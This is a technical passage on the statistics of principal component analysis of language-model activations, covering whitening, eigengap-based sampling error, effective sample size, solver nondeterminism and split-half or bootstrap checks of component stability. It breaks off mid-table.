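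Inside an attention head, even ordinary length is hard to defend. The head compares a query vector q with a key vector k through their dot product. If we double the first coordinate of every key and halve that of every query, all the dot products stay the same while the keys' variance along that coordinate quadruples. PCA on keys therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Yao and colleagues show that the problem remains with rotary position encoding, which restricts the allowed changes but still permits different scales for different pairs of coordinates. They suggest measuring the distance between two keys by

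d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over real queries. This distance equals the root-mean-square change in the dot product when one key replaces the other, so it has the same value in every equivalent version of the head.

### How whitening works

Standardization makes all the variances equal, and whitening removes the correlations as well. Starting from centered activations and the decomposition Σ = VΛVᵀ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, the steps are:

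1. Compute the scores Vᵀx, which are uncorrelated and have variances λ₁, …, λ_d.
2. Divide the i-th score by √λᵢ, so that every variance becomes 1.
3. If the result should resemble the original activations, rotate it back with V.

PCA whitening stops after step 2 and uses the matrix Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀ. Zero-phase (ZCA) whitening adds step 3, the rotation back, and uses the matrix VΛ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = Σ^(−1/2). For example, if the covariance matrix is [100, 3; 3, 1], the activation (10, 1) has principal-component scores of 10.03 and 0.70. PCA whitening divides these by their standard deviations, 10.00 and 0.95, to give (1.00, 0.73). ZCA whitening then rotates this result back to give (0.98, 0.76).

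Whitened data stays white under any rotation, so there are infinitely many whitening matrices. In *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) recommend correlation-based ZCA whitening to stay as close as possible to the original variables, and correlation-based PCA whitening to capture as much of the original variables as possible in a few coordinates.

Running PCA on data that has already been exactly whitened makes no sense. The covariance matrix is then the identity, whose eigenvalues all equal 1, so every direction has the same variance and any component that a program returns is arbitrary.

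Whitening can be useful when the covariance matrix comes from a different dataset than the one being analyzed. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1 in general text, but 110 and 4 in medical text. Ordinary PCA on the medical text returns the first axis. If we first whiten the medical activations using the general-text covariance matrix, the variances become 1.1 and 4, and PCA returns the second axis. This is the direction in which medical text has the most variance relative to general text, which may well be what the analyst wants to find.

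### Small eigenvalues and shrinkage

Whitening divides by √λᵢ, so it stretches the directions with the least variance, which often have the largest relative estimation error. Suppose 4,096 coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and an analyst estimates their covariance matrix from 8,192 independent activations. The true eigenvalues all equal 1, but the sample eigenvalues range from roughly (1 − √0.5)² ≈ 0.09 to (1 + √0.5)² ≈ 2.9.

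Whitening fresh activations with this estimate gives them a variance of about 11.7 along the direction with the smallest sample eigenvalue and 0.34 along the direction with the largest. The first principal component of the whitened activations would then be the direction whose variance the first sample underestimated most. With 4,096 activations or fewer, at least one sample eigenvalue is zero, so whitening would require dividing by zero.

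Shrinkage limits the damage by pulling the eigenvalues toward their average m:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + αmI,

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the sample eigenvalues in the example range from 0.54 to 1.96, and the variances of the whitened fresh activations range from about 0.5 to 1.8. A closely related method adds a constant ε to each eigenvalue before taking the inverse square root. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) describes this version for images, along with the option of keeping only the k largest eigenvalues.

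Shrinkage also dampens real low-variance directions. After ZCA whitening with the constant ε, the eigenvalues become λᵢ/(λᵢ + ε). Their order and the eigenvectors stay the same, so PCA finds the same components as in the original data. With ε = 1, for example, eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 1 become 0.99, 0.91 and 0.50, which leaves the first two almost tied.

### Whitening for similarity and for concepts

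The best-supported use of whitening in language models is comparing sentences. Su and colleagues proposed it in 2021 to remedy anisotropy in sentence embeddings (one vector per sentence). *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) explains that the method can also keep only some of the whitened dimensions, which saves storage and often improves search. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) reports that whitening helped its search method with three embedding models on two datasets, while simple dot-product search benefited mainly when the embeddings were anisotropic. These results justify whitening before measuring similarity, but not before interpreting components, because whitened data have equal variance in every direction and therefore no distinct principal components.

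Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had a different reason for choosing a scale. A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final activation with that token's unembedding vector, a row of the output matrix. Multiplying all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix A and the final activations by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves every score unchanged, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also explains. The model's output therefore doesn't determine which inner product to use for these vectors.

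Park and colleagues choose one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. These are concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. Their causal inner product is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where u and v are directions in the space of unembedding vectors and C is the covariance matrix of those vectors over the vocabulary. Using it amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors with C^(−1/2). As Feucht notes, C comes from the output matrix and not from activations on text, so activations do not generally become white in this geometry and PCA can still find preferred directions.

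The matching transformation for a final activation x is C^(1/2)x, not C^(−1/2)x. Its squared length is xᵀCx, the variance of the token scores over the vocabulary. Two transformed activations are therefore far apart when they give tokens very different relative scores. This is a good reason to use this scale for final activations when studying predictions. The reason is weaker in the middle of the network, because later blocks transform the activations before they reach the output matrix.

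It is more doubtful that this geometry reveals how a model organizes concepts. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that results about perpendicular concepts are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Even random directions are nearly perpendicular in such spaces, so a cosine close to zero is weak evidence for any particular inner product.

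Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the eigenvectors of the unembedding matrix help transfer concept directions from one language to another. They used 17 models and four language pairs, and whitened with an uncentered version of C plus a small constant on the diagonal. As a control, they kept the eigenvalues and replaced the eigenvectors with random ones. Whitening with the real eigenvectors beat plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with the random ones beat it in 51.0%, so neither helped much. The result gives no reason to prefer the real eigenvectors, though the test covers only one task and used C^(−1/2) rather than the C^(1/2) that the theory prescribes for activations.

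Acharya and colleagues found that in 13 of 17 models, directions for word-level concepts aligned more with the low-variance eigenvectors of the unembedding matrix than random directions did. Whitening with C^(−1/2) would magnify these concept directions and applying C^(1/2) would shrink them, so the choice of scale can determine whether PCA finds a concept.

### Comparing two scalings

Since no single scale suits every purpose, an analyst should compute the components under two scales that are both defensible for the question. For the residual stream, one could be the raw activations, after filtering out tokens whose activations have very large norms. The other could be the activations after normalization and multiplication by the next block's gains, which is the form that block receives. Standardized coordinates are a reasonable alternative when the question is about patterns shared by many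 coordinates. Full whitening is unsuitable because it gives every direction the same variance, which leaves no distinct components to compare.

Comparisons between raw and standardized components should use their scores on the same tokens rather than the cosine between the stored vectors, because the vectors' entries are in different units. For the covariance matrix [100, 3; 3, 1], the raw and standardized first components are 43 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.73. The standardized score is (x₁/10 + x₂)/√2, and its correlation with the raw score is 0.81. The components are therefore related but not interchangeable, since their scores share about 65% of their variance.

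Components can also change order, so each one needs to be compared with all the leading components from the other scaling. One way is to regress its scores on the other set's first k scores and report the share of variance explained. If that share is high but no single component matches closely, the component has probably mixed with its neighbors. Canonical correlations compare the subspaces as a whole, as the cosines of principal angles do. They are the correlations between the best-matching combinations of the two sets of scores, and the smallest one shows whether either set lacks a direction found in the other.

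There is no natural cutoff, but a component can reasonably be considered robust to the choice of scaling if its scores under the two scalings have a squared correlation of at least 0.9. A component that appears under only one scaling may still be real, but its description has to include the scaling. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) presents results for Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors with whitening in the main text and without it in an appendix, and reports that its conclusions hold similarly in both.

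## Testing whether the eigenvalues are far enough apart

The less data there is, the further apart two eigenvalues need to be. Eigenvalues of 10 and 9 are hard to tell apart with 100 independent activations but easy with 100,000. An analyst can estimate the error in a component from the eigenvalues and the sample size before naming the component or rerunning the analysis.

### How two components mix

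Let Σ be the population covariance matrix, Σ̂ the sample covariance matrix and E = Σ̂ − Σ the sampling error. We can write the i-th sample component as the true one plus small amounts of the others, v̂ᵢ ≈ vᵢ + Σⱼ cⱼvⱼ. Substitute this into Σ̂v̂ᵢ = λ̂ᵢv̂ᵢ, take the dot product with vⱼ and drop every product of two small terms. The result is λⱼcⱼ + vⱼᵀEvᵢ = λᵢcⱼ, or

cⱼ = vⱼᵀEvᵢ / (λᵢ − λⱼ).

The numerator is the sample covariance between the scores on components i and j. Its true value is zero, but a finite sample gives a nonzero value by chance. If the activations are normally distributed, the two scores are independent with variances λᵢ and λⱼ. Their product then has variance λᵢλⱼ, and the average of n such products has variance λᵢλⱼ/n. Dividing by the squared eigengap gives

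variance of cⱼ = λᵢλⱼ / (n(λᵢ − λⱼ)²).

When cⱼ is small, it is the angle in radians by which component i turns toward component j. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, derive the same formula for climate maps and point out that the error depends only on n and the ratio of the two eigenvalues. Halving the angle requires four times as many activations.

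Take eigenvalues of 10, 9 and 1 and a sample of 1,000 activations.

| Components | Standard deviation of the angle between them |
|---|---|
| First and second | √(90/1,000) = 0.30 radian, or 17° |
| First and third | √(10/81,000) = 0.011 radian, or 0.6° |
| Second and third | √(9/64,000) = 0.012 radian, or 0.7° |

The first two components rotate by about 17 degrees within their plane, while the plane typically tilts by only 0.9 degrees (the last two rows combined). A plot of the first two scores is therefore reliable, but its separate axes are not.

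The estimate of 17 degrees is slightly too low because the formula assumes that the sampling error is much smaller than the eigengap. Here the sample variances along v₁ and v₂ differ by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. In about one sample in 20, the sample variance is larger along v₂, so the first sample component is closer to v₂ than to v₁.

The squared angles toward different components add up, so the nearest neighbor rarely accounts for all of a component's error. In the winter weather maps that Quadrelli and colleagues analyzed, mixing with the second component caused about half the error in the first, and mixing with the third, fourth and fifth caused another quarter. Later components also have neighbors on both sides, so they are usually less certain than the first even when their nearest eigenvalue is equally far away.

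### The Davis–Kahan bound

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the rotation without assuming anything about the distribution of the data. In the version by Yu and colleagues, the angle θ between the j-th sample component and the true one satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_op / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

The operator norm ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_op is the largest error, positive or negative, in the variance along any direction. The classical version measures the gap between population and sample eigenvalues, whereas this one uses only population eigenvalues. It also covers blocks. For k consecutive components, the square root of the summed squared sines of the principal angles is at most

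2 min(√k ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_op, ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_F) / gap,

where the gap is the smallest distance between an eigenvalue in the block and one outside it.

With eigenvalues of 10, 9 and 1 and 1,000 activations, the operator norm of the covariance error is typically about 0.6. The bound on the sine of the first component's tilt is then 1.2, which is useless because a sine can't exceed 1. For the plane of the first two components, the gap is 8 and the bound is about 0.19, or 11 degrees. That is more than ten times the typical tilt of 0.9 degrees.

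The bound is loose because it must hold for the worst possible error of a given size. Suppose the population matrix is diag(3, 1) and the sample matrix is diag(2 − ε, 2) for some tiny positive ε. The operator norm of the difference is 1 + ε and the gap between the population eigenvalues is 2, so the bound is also 1 + ε. The first component moves from the first axis to the second, so the sine of the angle between the two components is 1. Yu and colleagues use examples like this to show that the constant 2 in the bound can't be reduced.

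Random sampling rarely produces an error that mixes two components as much as its size allows. To first order, the mixing of components i and j depends on the error only through vⱼᵀEvᵢ, whereas the operator norm reflects every direction and grows with the dimension. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem Under a Moderate Gap Condition*, illustrate the difference with a symmetric d × d matrix of independent random errors of variance 1. Its operator norm is about 2√d, or 128 for d = 4,096, while vⱼᵀEvᵢ for two fixed directions grows no faster than log d. To guarantee an eigenvector error below 0.01, the classical theorem requires a gap of about 157 times the operator norm. Tran and Vu prove a bound that applies to gaps as small as four times the norm and is much tighter when the eigenvalues are large and the error is unrelated to the eigenvectors. Sampling errors in a covariance matrix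 are larger along high-variance directions, so they don't quite fit the random example, but the classical bound is loose for the same reason.

The worst case matters more when two covariance matrices differ because of a choice, such as a new mix of texts. Such a difference can lie mostly along one or two directions, which may be the ones that rotate the component.

*How close are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the sample and actual covariance matrices?* (Loukas, 2017) bounds the overlap between sample component i and true component j using the distance between their eigenvalues, |λᵢ − λⱼ|, instead of the smallest gap. In an example with 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, each with 784 pixels, far fewer than 784 images were enough to estimate the first and fourth components.

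### North's rule of thumb

Climate scientists often use a simpler test that North and colleagues proposed in 1982. For normally distributed data, the standard error of an eigenvalue is approximately

λ√(2/n).

Shea explains in *Empirical Orthogonal Function (EOF) Analysis and Rotated EOF Analysis* that the rule helps to decide whether an eigenvalue is distinct from its nearest neighbor. In one common form of the rule, two eigenvalues count as distinct if their intervals of plus or minus one standard error don't overlap.

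In the example with 1,000 activations, the intervals are 10 ± 0.45, 9 ± 0.40 and 1 ± 0.04. None overlap, so all three eigenvalues pass the test, even though the first component is typically 17 degrees off. Quadrelli and colleagues calculated that when two intervals just touch, the expected cosine between the sample component and the true one is about 0.94, or a typical angle of 20 degrees. They consider this fairly reliable for climate maps, but it is a large error for a direction that someone wants to name and use for steering.

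Two eigenvalues that are equal in the population can also pass the rule, because PCA first picks the direction with the most sample variance, which pushes the sample eigenvalues apart. For an isolated pair of equal eigenvalues, the chance that their sample gap exceeds m standard errors is about exp(−m²/4). For a nearly equal pair whose true gap is m standard errors, the mixing formula gives a typical angle of about 0.71/m radians.

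| Gap in standard errors | Typical angle if this is the true gap | Chance of a sample gap this large if the true eigenvalues are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20° | 37% |
| 4 | 10° | 1.8% |
| 7 | 6° | 0.0005% |
| 14 | 3° | practically zero |

A gap of two standard errors, where the intervals touch, is therefore weak evidence that a component exists. Seven standard errors is a more sensible minimum for interpreting a single component. Even then, the sample gap tends to exceed the true gap when eigenvalues are close, so angles calculated from sample eigenvalues are somewhat too small.

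Quadrelli and colleagues call a group of eigenvalues that fail the test an effective multiplet, and advise keeping or dropping all of the corresponding components together. With eigenvalues of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 2, for example, keeping three components is safe, but keeping two would split the multiplet. An isolated pair of eigenvalues can also become a multiplet temporarily if the two cross during training.

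### Spectra that decay

A plot of eigenvalues usually falls steeply and then flattens, which makes the later components much harder to estimate. Suppose the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−α). The gap to the next eigenvalue is then about αλₖ/k, and substituting this into the mixing formula gives a variance of roughly

k²/(nα²).

The number of activations needed therefore grows with the square of the component's rank. For α = 1, the exact formula for mixing with the next component gives k(k + 1)/n.

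| Component | Independent activations for a typical mixing angle of 0.1 radian (α = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1st | 200 |
| 10th | 11,000 |
| 100th | 1.01 million |
| 1,000th | 100 million |

These numbers include only mixing with the next component. With 4,096 dimensions and a million activations, the hundredth component's mixing with all the others adds up to a typical total error of about 0.18 radian, or 10 degrees. A steeper spectrum, with α = 2, cuts the required sample size to about a quarter, but that size still grows with k².

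Exponential decay is much more favorable. If every eigenvalue is r times the one before it, the variance of the mixing between neighbors is r/(n(1 − r)²) throughout the spectrum, where n is the number of activations. A mixing angle of 0.1 radian then takes about 9,000 activations when r = 0.9 and about 990,000 when r = 0.99.

The leading eigenvalues of language-model activations seem to fall exponentially, followed by a long tail of small eigenvalues that are almost constant. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) shows this pattern in normalized token representations from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OPT-13B. Because the eigenvalues in the tail are so close together, the individual directions there are nearly arbitrary.

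The flatness of that tail may be partly artificial. Zang and colleagues added the same small constant to every eigenvalue to keep the covariance matrix invertible, and such a constant hides any further decay below its own size. They also don't give a decay rate or fit a power law, so the values of α and r above are only illustrations. An analyst can avoid guessing by putting the measured eigenvalues into the mixing formula and adding up the result over all j ≠ i:

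total squared error of component i ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ λᵢλⱼ/(λᵢ − λⱼ)².

When the first eigenvalue is much larger than all the others, the expected squared angle between the estimated and true first components, in radians, is about (1 − s)/(ns), where s is the first component's share of the total variance and n is the number of independent activations. With a share of 10% and 1,000 activations, the typical error is about 5 degrees. The number of dimensions affects this error only through s.

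### Few activations in many dimensions

When a sample has fewer activations (n) than dimensions (d), at least d − n + 1 eigenvalues of its covariance matrix are exactly zero, because the centered activations span at most n − 1 directions. The components corresponding to these zero eigenvalues are an arbitrary basis for the directions in which the sample doesn't vary.

This limits what anyone can conclude about the rank of the activations from a small sample. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that many different steering vectors have nearly the same effect on a model's output. They collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the singular values of the covariance matrix above 0.01. They found ranks of 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with d = 4,096, and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for which they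 give d = 2,048. They concluded that the vast majority of the activation space has no effect on the output.

With 200 prompts, the paper would have found a similar result even if the activations had varied equally in every direction. The rank could not have exceeded 200, which leaves at least 95% of the directions in Llama and 90% in Qwen without variance in the sample. The measured ranks are below 200, so the cutoff of 0.01 also removed some directions. But because the cutoff is fixed, multiplying all the activations by 10 would put more singular values above it without changing the model's geometry. The paper also reports that a rank of 57 in 4,096 dimensions leaves out 94.3% of the directions, but its own formula gives 98.6%.

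Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions without variance are the ones that don't affect the output. Their proof doesn't depend on the estimate, because it needs only one direction that doesn't affect the output. To measure the rank, they would have to increase the number of prompts well beyond d and check that the count stops rising.

Even with n larger than d, a real direction can disappear in the noise. The standard way to study this is the spiked model, in which all the population eigenvalues equal 1 except for a few larger ones, called spikes. Let γ = d/n and let ℓ be the size of a spike. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models with non-Gaussian data*, give the limit for large d and n. The squared cosine between the sample component and the true one tends to

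(1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)) if ℓ > 1 + √γ,

and to 0 otherwise. Below the threshold 1 + √(d/n), the sample component is asymptotically perpendicular to the true one.

For d = n, the threshold is 2. A spike of 3 is well above it, yet the squared cosine between the sample component and the true one is only (1 − 1/4)/(1 + 1/2) = 0.5, which means they are 45 degrees apart. The sample eigenvalue doesn't show this error. It tends to ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1) = 4.5, which is 50% above the true value of 3, while the noise eigenvalues reach only 4.

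The mixing formula explains where the 45 degrees come from. With d = n = 4,096, the component typically turns toward each of the 4,095 noise directions by √(3/(4,096 · 4)), or about 0.8 degrees. That is negligible for one direction, but the squared angles add up to about 0.75. The exact limit for the squared tangent of the total angle is

γℓ/((ℓ − 1)² − γ),

which is the first-order sum γℓ/(ℓ − 1)² divided by 1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)². For d = n and a spike of 3, this is 0.75/0.75 = 1, or 45 degrees. As the spike approaches the threshold, the divisor approaches zero and the angle approaches 90 degrees.

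The table gives the limiting angle for d = 4,096.

| Spike | n = 410 | n = 4,096 | n = 40,960 | n = 409,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 90° | 25° | 8° |
| 3 | 90° | 45° | 15° | 5° |
| 10 | 50° | 19° | 6° | 2° |
| 100 | 18° | 6° | 2° | 0.6° |

Solving the threshold for the sample size gives n > d/(ℓ − 1)², where n is the number of activations, d is the number of dimensions, and ℓ is the direction's variance divided by the background variance. A direction with 10% more variance than the background is therefore detectable only with more than 100d activations, or about 410,000 here. A very strong direction is detectable with fewer activations than dimensions.

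The threshold is less sharp in a finite sample, but *Finite Sample Approximation Results for Principal Component Analysis* (Nadler, 2008) shows that the first component can still lose the true direction suddenly. As the noise increases or the sample shrinks, the largest noise eigenvalue may overtake the eigenvalue of the true direction. The first component then jumps to the random direction of that noise eigenvalue. An analyst who removes a few hundred activations and gets a completely different first component may have crossed this point.

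The background in real activations isn't flat, so the spiked model is only a rough guide. *Eigenvectors of some large sample covariance matrix ensembles* (Ledoit and Péché, 2009) covers general spectra and includes an example in which the population eigenvalues are spread evenly between 5 and 6. The first sample component began to stray strongly from the leading population components once the sample fell below ten times the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 41,000 independent activations. The number needed per dimension varies with how far a direction stands out, as the table above shows.

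### Counting independent activations

These formulas assume independent activations, but activations from the same document are not independent. The tokens share a topic, language, author and format, and attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A million tokens can therefore have an effective sample size far below a million.

Weather records have a similar problem, because one month resembles the next. Quadrelli and colleagues corrected for it with

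n_eff = n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²),

where r is the correlation between successive observations. Their 168 months counted as about 150 near the ground and about 110 in the stratosphere. The correlation is squared because mixing depends on products of two scores, and for independent scores the correlations multiply. If the scores of neighboring tokens had a correlation of 0.9 that decayed geometrically with distance, a million tokens would count as about 105,000.

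Geometric decay is too optimistic for text when the topic stays the same from the first token to the last. Suppose instead that N tokens come from documents of m tokens each, and that any two tokens in the same document have correlation rᵢ in their scores on component i and rⱼ in their scores on component j. The variance of the average product grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)rᵢrⱼ, so

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)rᵢrⱼ).

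A million tokens from 1,953 documents of 512 tokens each, with both correlations equal to 0.3, have an effective sample size of about 21,300. Doubling the number of documents doubles the effective sample size, while doubling the length of every document raises it by only 1%. In the power-law example, limiting the hundredth component's mixing with its neighbor to 0.1 radian would take about 47 million such tokens.

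The effective sample size also differs between components in the same dataset. A pair of components that mainly reflect topic might have correlations of 0.8 within a document, which would reduce the million tokens to about 3,000. Components that reflect part of speech probably vary much more from token to token and so have larger effective samples. When the correlations are unknown, the number of documents is a cautious choice for n if the documents are independent. Duplicates or many articles from one website would require a smaller n.

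### Why heavy tails enlarge the error

The factor λᵢλⱼ in the mixing formula comes from assuming normally distributed activations. For independent activations with finite fourth moments, the variance of the product zᵢzⱼ of two centered scores is the average of zᵢ²zⱼ², because scores on different population components are uncorrelated. This average exceeds λᵢλⱼ if the same tokens tend to have extreme scores on both components.

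Suppose 1% of the activations are 10 times as long as the others but otherwise follow the same normal distribution. The average of zᵢ²zⱼ² is then about 25 times λᵢλⱼ. The typical mixing angle is therefore about five times as large as the formula predicts, and 1,000 activations give only as much precision as about 40 normally distributed ones. In the example with eigenvalues of 10, 9 and 1, the first two components would be effectively arbitrary within their plane.

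Johnstone and Yang's formula for the variance of a sample component contains a corresponding extra term. It vanishes for normal data, and also when the scores are independent of each other, even if each has heavy tails. So a histogram of one component's scores is not enough to judge the effect. The analyst should calculate

average of zᵢ²zⱼ² / (λᵢλⱼ)

for neighboring components and divide the effective sample size by it. A ratio near 1 supports the normal formula. A ratio of 25 suggests that a few long activations control the result, and that filtering them out or dividing each activation by its norm would help more than collecting extra text. The ratio itself can be unreliable if it depends on a handful of tokens, which is one reason to check the answer by resampling whole documents.

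### Error from the solver

A program can return a poor component even when the sample is large enough. Computing all the components of a wide matrix is slow, so many libraries use randomized SVD. The algorithm multiplies the data by random vectors to find a small subspace that should contain the leading components, then runs an exact decomposition within it. Multiplying repeatedly by the covariance matrix improves the subspace, because each multiplication scales a direction by its eigenvalue. Four multiplications shrink a direction with eigenvalue 1 by a factor of 10,000 relative to one with eigenvalue 10, but they shrink a direction with eigenvalue 9 by only about a third. The method is therefore least accurate when many eigenvalues are close together.

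The random vectors also differ between runs unless the user fixes the seed. According to the manual page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.utils.extmath.randomized_svd*, passing an integer as the random state gives the same result across calls.

The steering library repeng didn't test whether the eigenvalues were far enough apart, according to *Two bugs in repeng*. Its training function let scikit-learn choose the solver, and for activations with more than 500 dimensions scikit-learn chose randomized SVD without a fixed seed, so identical inputs gave a different vector on every run. The differences were too small to notice for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between vectors from different runs fell to 0.52 to 0.90, which corresponds to angles of 59 to 26 degrees. The author reported the problem as GitHub issue 78 and proposed a one-line fix that switches to the full solver.

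Fixing the seed would also have made the runs agree, but on an inaccurate vector. The full solver removes this error and leaves only the sampling error. If the full solver is too slow, the analyst can increase the number of multiplications until runs with different seeds give the same components. Strong dependence on the seed is a useful warning because it often comes from a small eigengap.

Rounding in single precision can also cause errors in the eigenvalues of around 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the largest one. If massive activations raise the largest eigenvalue to 2,000 while the ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, the rounding error is about 0.0001. Spread over 4,096 dimensions, that variance averages about 0.00024 per direction, and the gaps between neighboring eigenvalues in the tail are far smaller. Filtering out the massive activations first or computing in double precision avoids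 the problem.

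## Repeating the analysis on new samples and datasets

The error formulas assume normally distributed scores and a known effective sample size, and real activations may not meet either condition. Repeating the PCA on other documents from the same source measures the sampling error directly. A different corpus has its own covariance matrix and therefore its own components, so repeating the PCA there also captures differences between the corpora.

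### Resampling whole documents

To measure split-half agreement, an analyst randomly assigns documents to two halves, runs the whole analysis on each, and compares the components. The analyst has to compute the mean, the norm cutoff and any standard deviations separately for each half, or the halves will share part of their error. Near-duplicates and pages from the same website should go in the same half.

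Randomly assigning individual tokens to the two halves, instead of whole documents, makes components look far too stable. Consider again a million tokens from 1,953 documents, where two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.3 in their scores on each of two components. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10 and 9. The first components of the two halves typically differ by about 1 degree if the analyst splits by token and by about 7.5 degrees if the analyst splits by document. A token split puts text from every document into both halves, so both share any error due to the choice of documents, and comparing them doesn't reveal it.

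The angle between the halves' components is larger than the error in the full-sample component, because each half contains only half the documents and both halves contribute error. When the angles are small, the full-sample error is typically half the angle between the halves, or about 3.7 degrees in this example. A single split can give a small angle by chance, so it is better to make 20 or more splits and report the median and range. The spread between splits is not a standard error, because they all reuse the same documents.

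In a bootstrap, the analyst draws as many documents as the original sample contains, with replacement, and keeps every token of each document drawn. Some documents appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The analyst repeats this a few hundred times, recomputes the components each time, and measures how far each component is from the original one.

This doesn't require running the model again. The analyst can divide the documents into, say, 50 groups and store three things for each group b: the number of tokens n_b, the sum of their activations s_b, and the matrix M_b = X_bᵀX_b, where the rows of X_b are the group's activations. If a draw includes group b w_b times, its covariance matrix is

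Σ* = Σ_b w_bM_b / Σ_b w_bn_b − x̄x̄ᵀ, with x̄ = Σ_b w_bs_b / Σ_b w_bn_b.

With 4,096 coordinates in double precision, each M_b takes 134 megabytes, and all 50 take 6.7 gigabytes. Split halves can use the same stored matrices.

Bootstrap results can be too optimistic when eigenvalues are nearly tied. Suppose the two largest eigenvalues are equal in the population, so the first component could be any direction in a plane. The bootstrap treats the chance gap between the sample eigenvalues as real. When that gap is of median size, the first components of the bootstrap samples are on average only about 22 degrees from that of the original sample. Two separate halves of the data would give unrelated directions in the plane, which are 45 degrees apart on average. It therefore makes sense to use split halves to decide whether a component exists and the bootstrap to estimate the error of one that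 clearly does.

### Matching components before comparing them

Components from two samples may have opposite signs or a different order. An analyst can match them as follows:

1. Take the first k components of one sample and a longer list from the other, such as 10 and 20, because a component may have dropped a few places.
2. Compute the absolute cosine between every pair.
3. Choose the one-to-one assignment with the largest total squared cosine. SciPy's *linear_sum_assignment* solves this problem exactly.
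4. Flip the sign of any matched component whose cosine is negative.

The table gives invented cosines for the first three components of two halves.

| | Half B, first | Half B, second | Half B, third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, first | 0.05 | −0.98 | 0.06 |
| Half A, second | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Half A, third | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Comparing components by rank would give absolute cosines of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.70, which would suggest that the components failed to replicate. After matching, the cosines are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.70. The first two components have only swapped places, and one has changed sign. The third is only partly reproduced, because the squared cosines in its row sum to 0.50, which means 50% of its squared length lies outside the span of the first three components from the other half of the data.

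Picking the best match raises chance agreement, so the baseline must use the same matching. The analyst can compute it by replacing the second sample's components with random perpendicular directions and repeating steps 2 and 3. In a bootstrap, the analyst should match each new set of components to the original set and flip signs where needed before averaging, because components with opposite signs would cancel.

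Rotating one whole set of vectors to fit the other removes the differences that a test of single components should measure. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (Staniszewski and Łańcucki, 2025) used such a rotation to compare the key vectors of different attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity between heads was typically below 0.2 before the rotation and much higher after it. This is evidence that the keys of different heads are arranged alike up to a rotation, although the heads use different directions for the same tokens.

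### When the subspace agrees but its components don't

High subspace overlap with low cosines for single components usually means that components with similar eigenvalues have mixed. To check this for a component v from the first sample, let W be the matrix whose columns are the second sample's first k components. The largest squared cosine between v and any column of W measures the best single match, and ‖Wᵀv‖² measures how much of v lies in the span of all k columns.

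| Best single match | Share of v in the subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The component recurs |
| Low | High | It has mixed with other leading components |
| Low | Low | It is not among the second sample's leading components |

Computing the overlap for every k shows where a group of mixed components ends. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 2, as before, and each half is large enough to separate the fourth component from the first three but too small to separate those three from one another. The expected overlap is then about 0.33 for k = 1, 0.67 for k = 2 and nearly 1 for k = 3, where the group ends.

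An analyst who needs a single direction within a reproducible subspace can use labels to choose one, for example by projecting the difference between two class means onto the subspace. The analyst then needs to test that direction separately, on documents not used to choose it.

A component can rotate substantially with little change in its variance on held-out text, so directions need to be compared directly. If the top two eigenvalues are 10 and 9, a first component that has turned 45 degrees toward the second still has a variance of 9.5, or 95% of the maximum. Reconstruction error is just as insensitive to this rotation, since it depends only on the subspace the components span.

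### Why a new corpus changes the target

Suppose an analyst pools two corpora with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, and the second supplies a fraction p of the tokens. The earlier split of the covariance matrix into variation within groups and variation between their means then becomes

Σ = (1 − p)Σ₁ + pΣ₂ + p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ.

Suppose two corpora each have the covariance matrix diag(4, 1), their means are 4 apart on the second axis, and a fraction p of the pooled data comes from one of them. The pooled variance on the first axis is 4 for every p. On the second axis it is 1 + 16p(1 − p), which exceeds 4 when p(1 − p) is above 3/16, meaning that the smaller corpus makes up more than a quarter of the data.

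| Share of the smaller corpus | Variance on first axis | Variance on second axis | First component |
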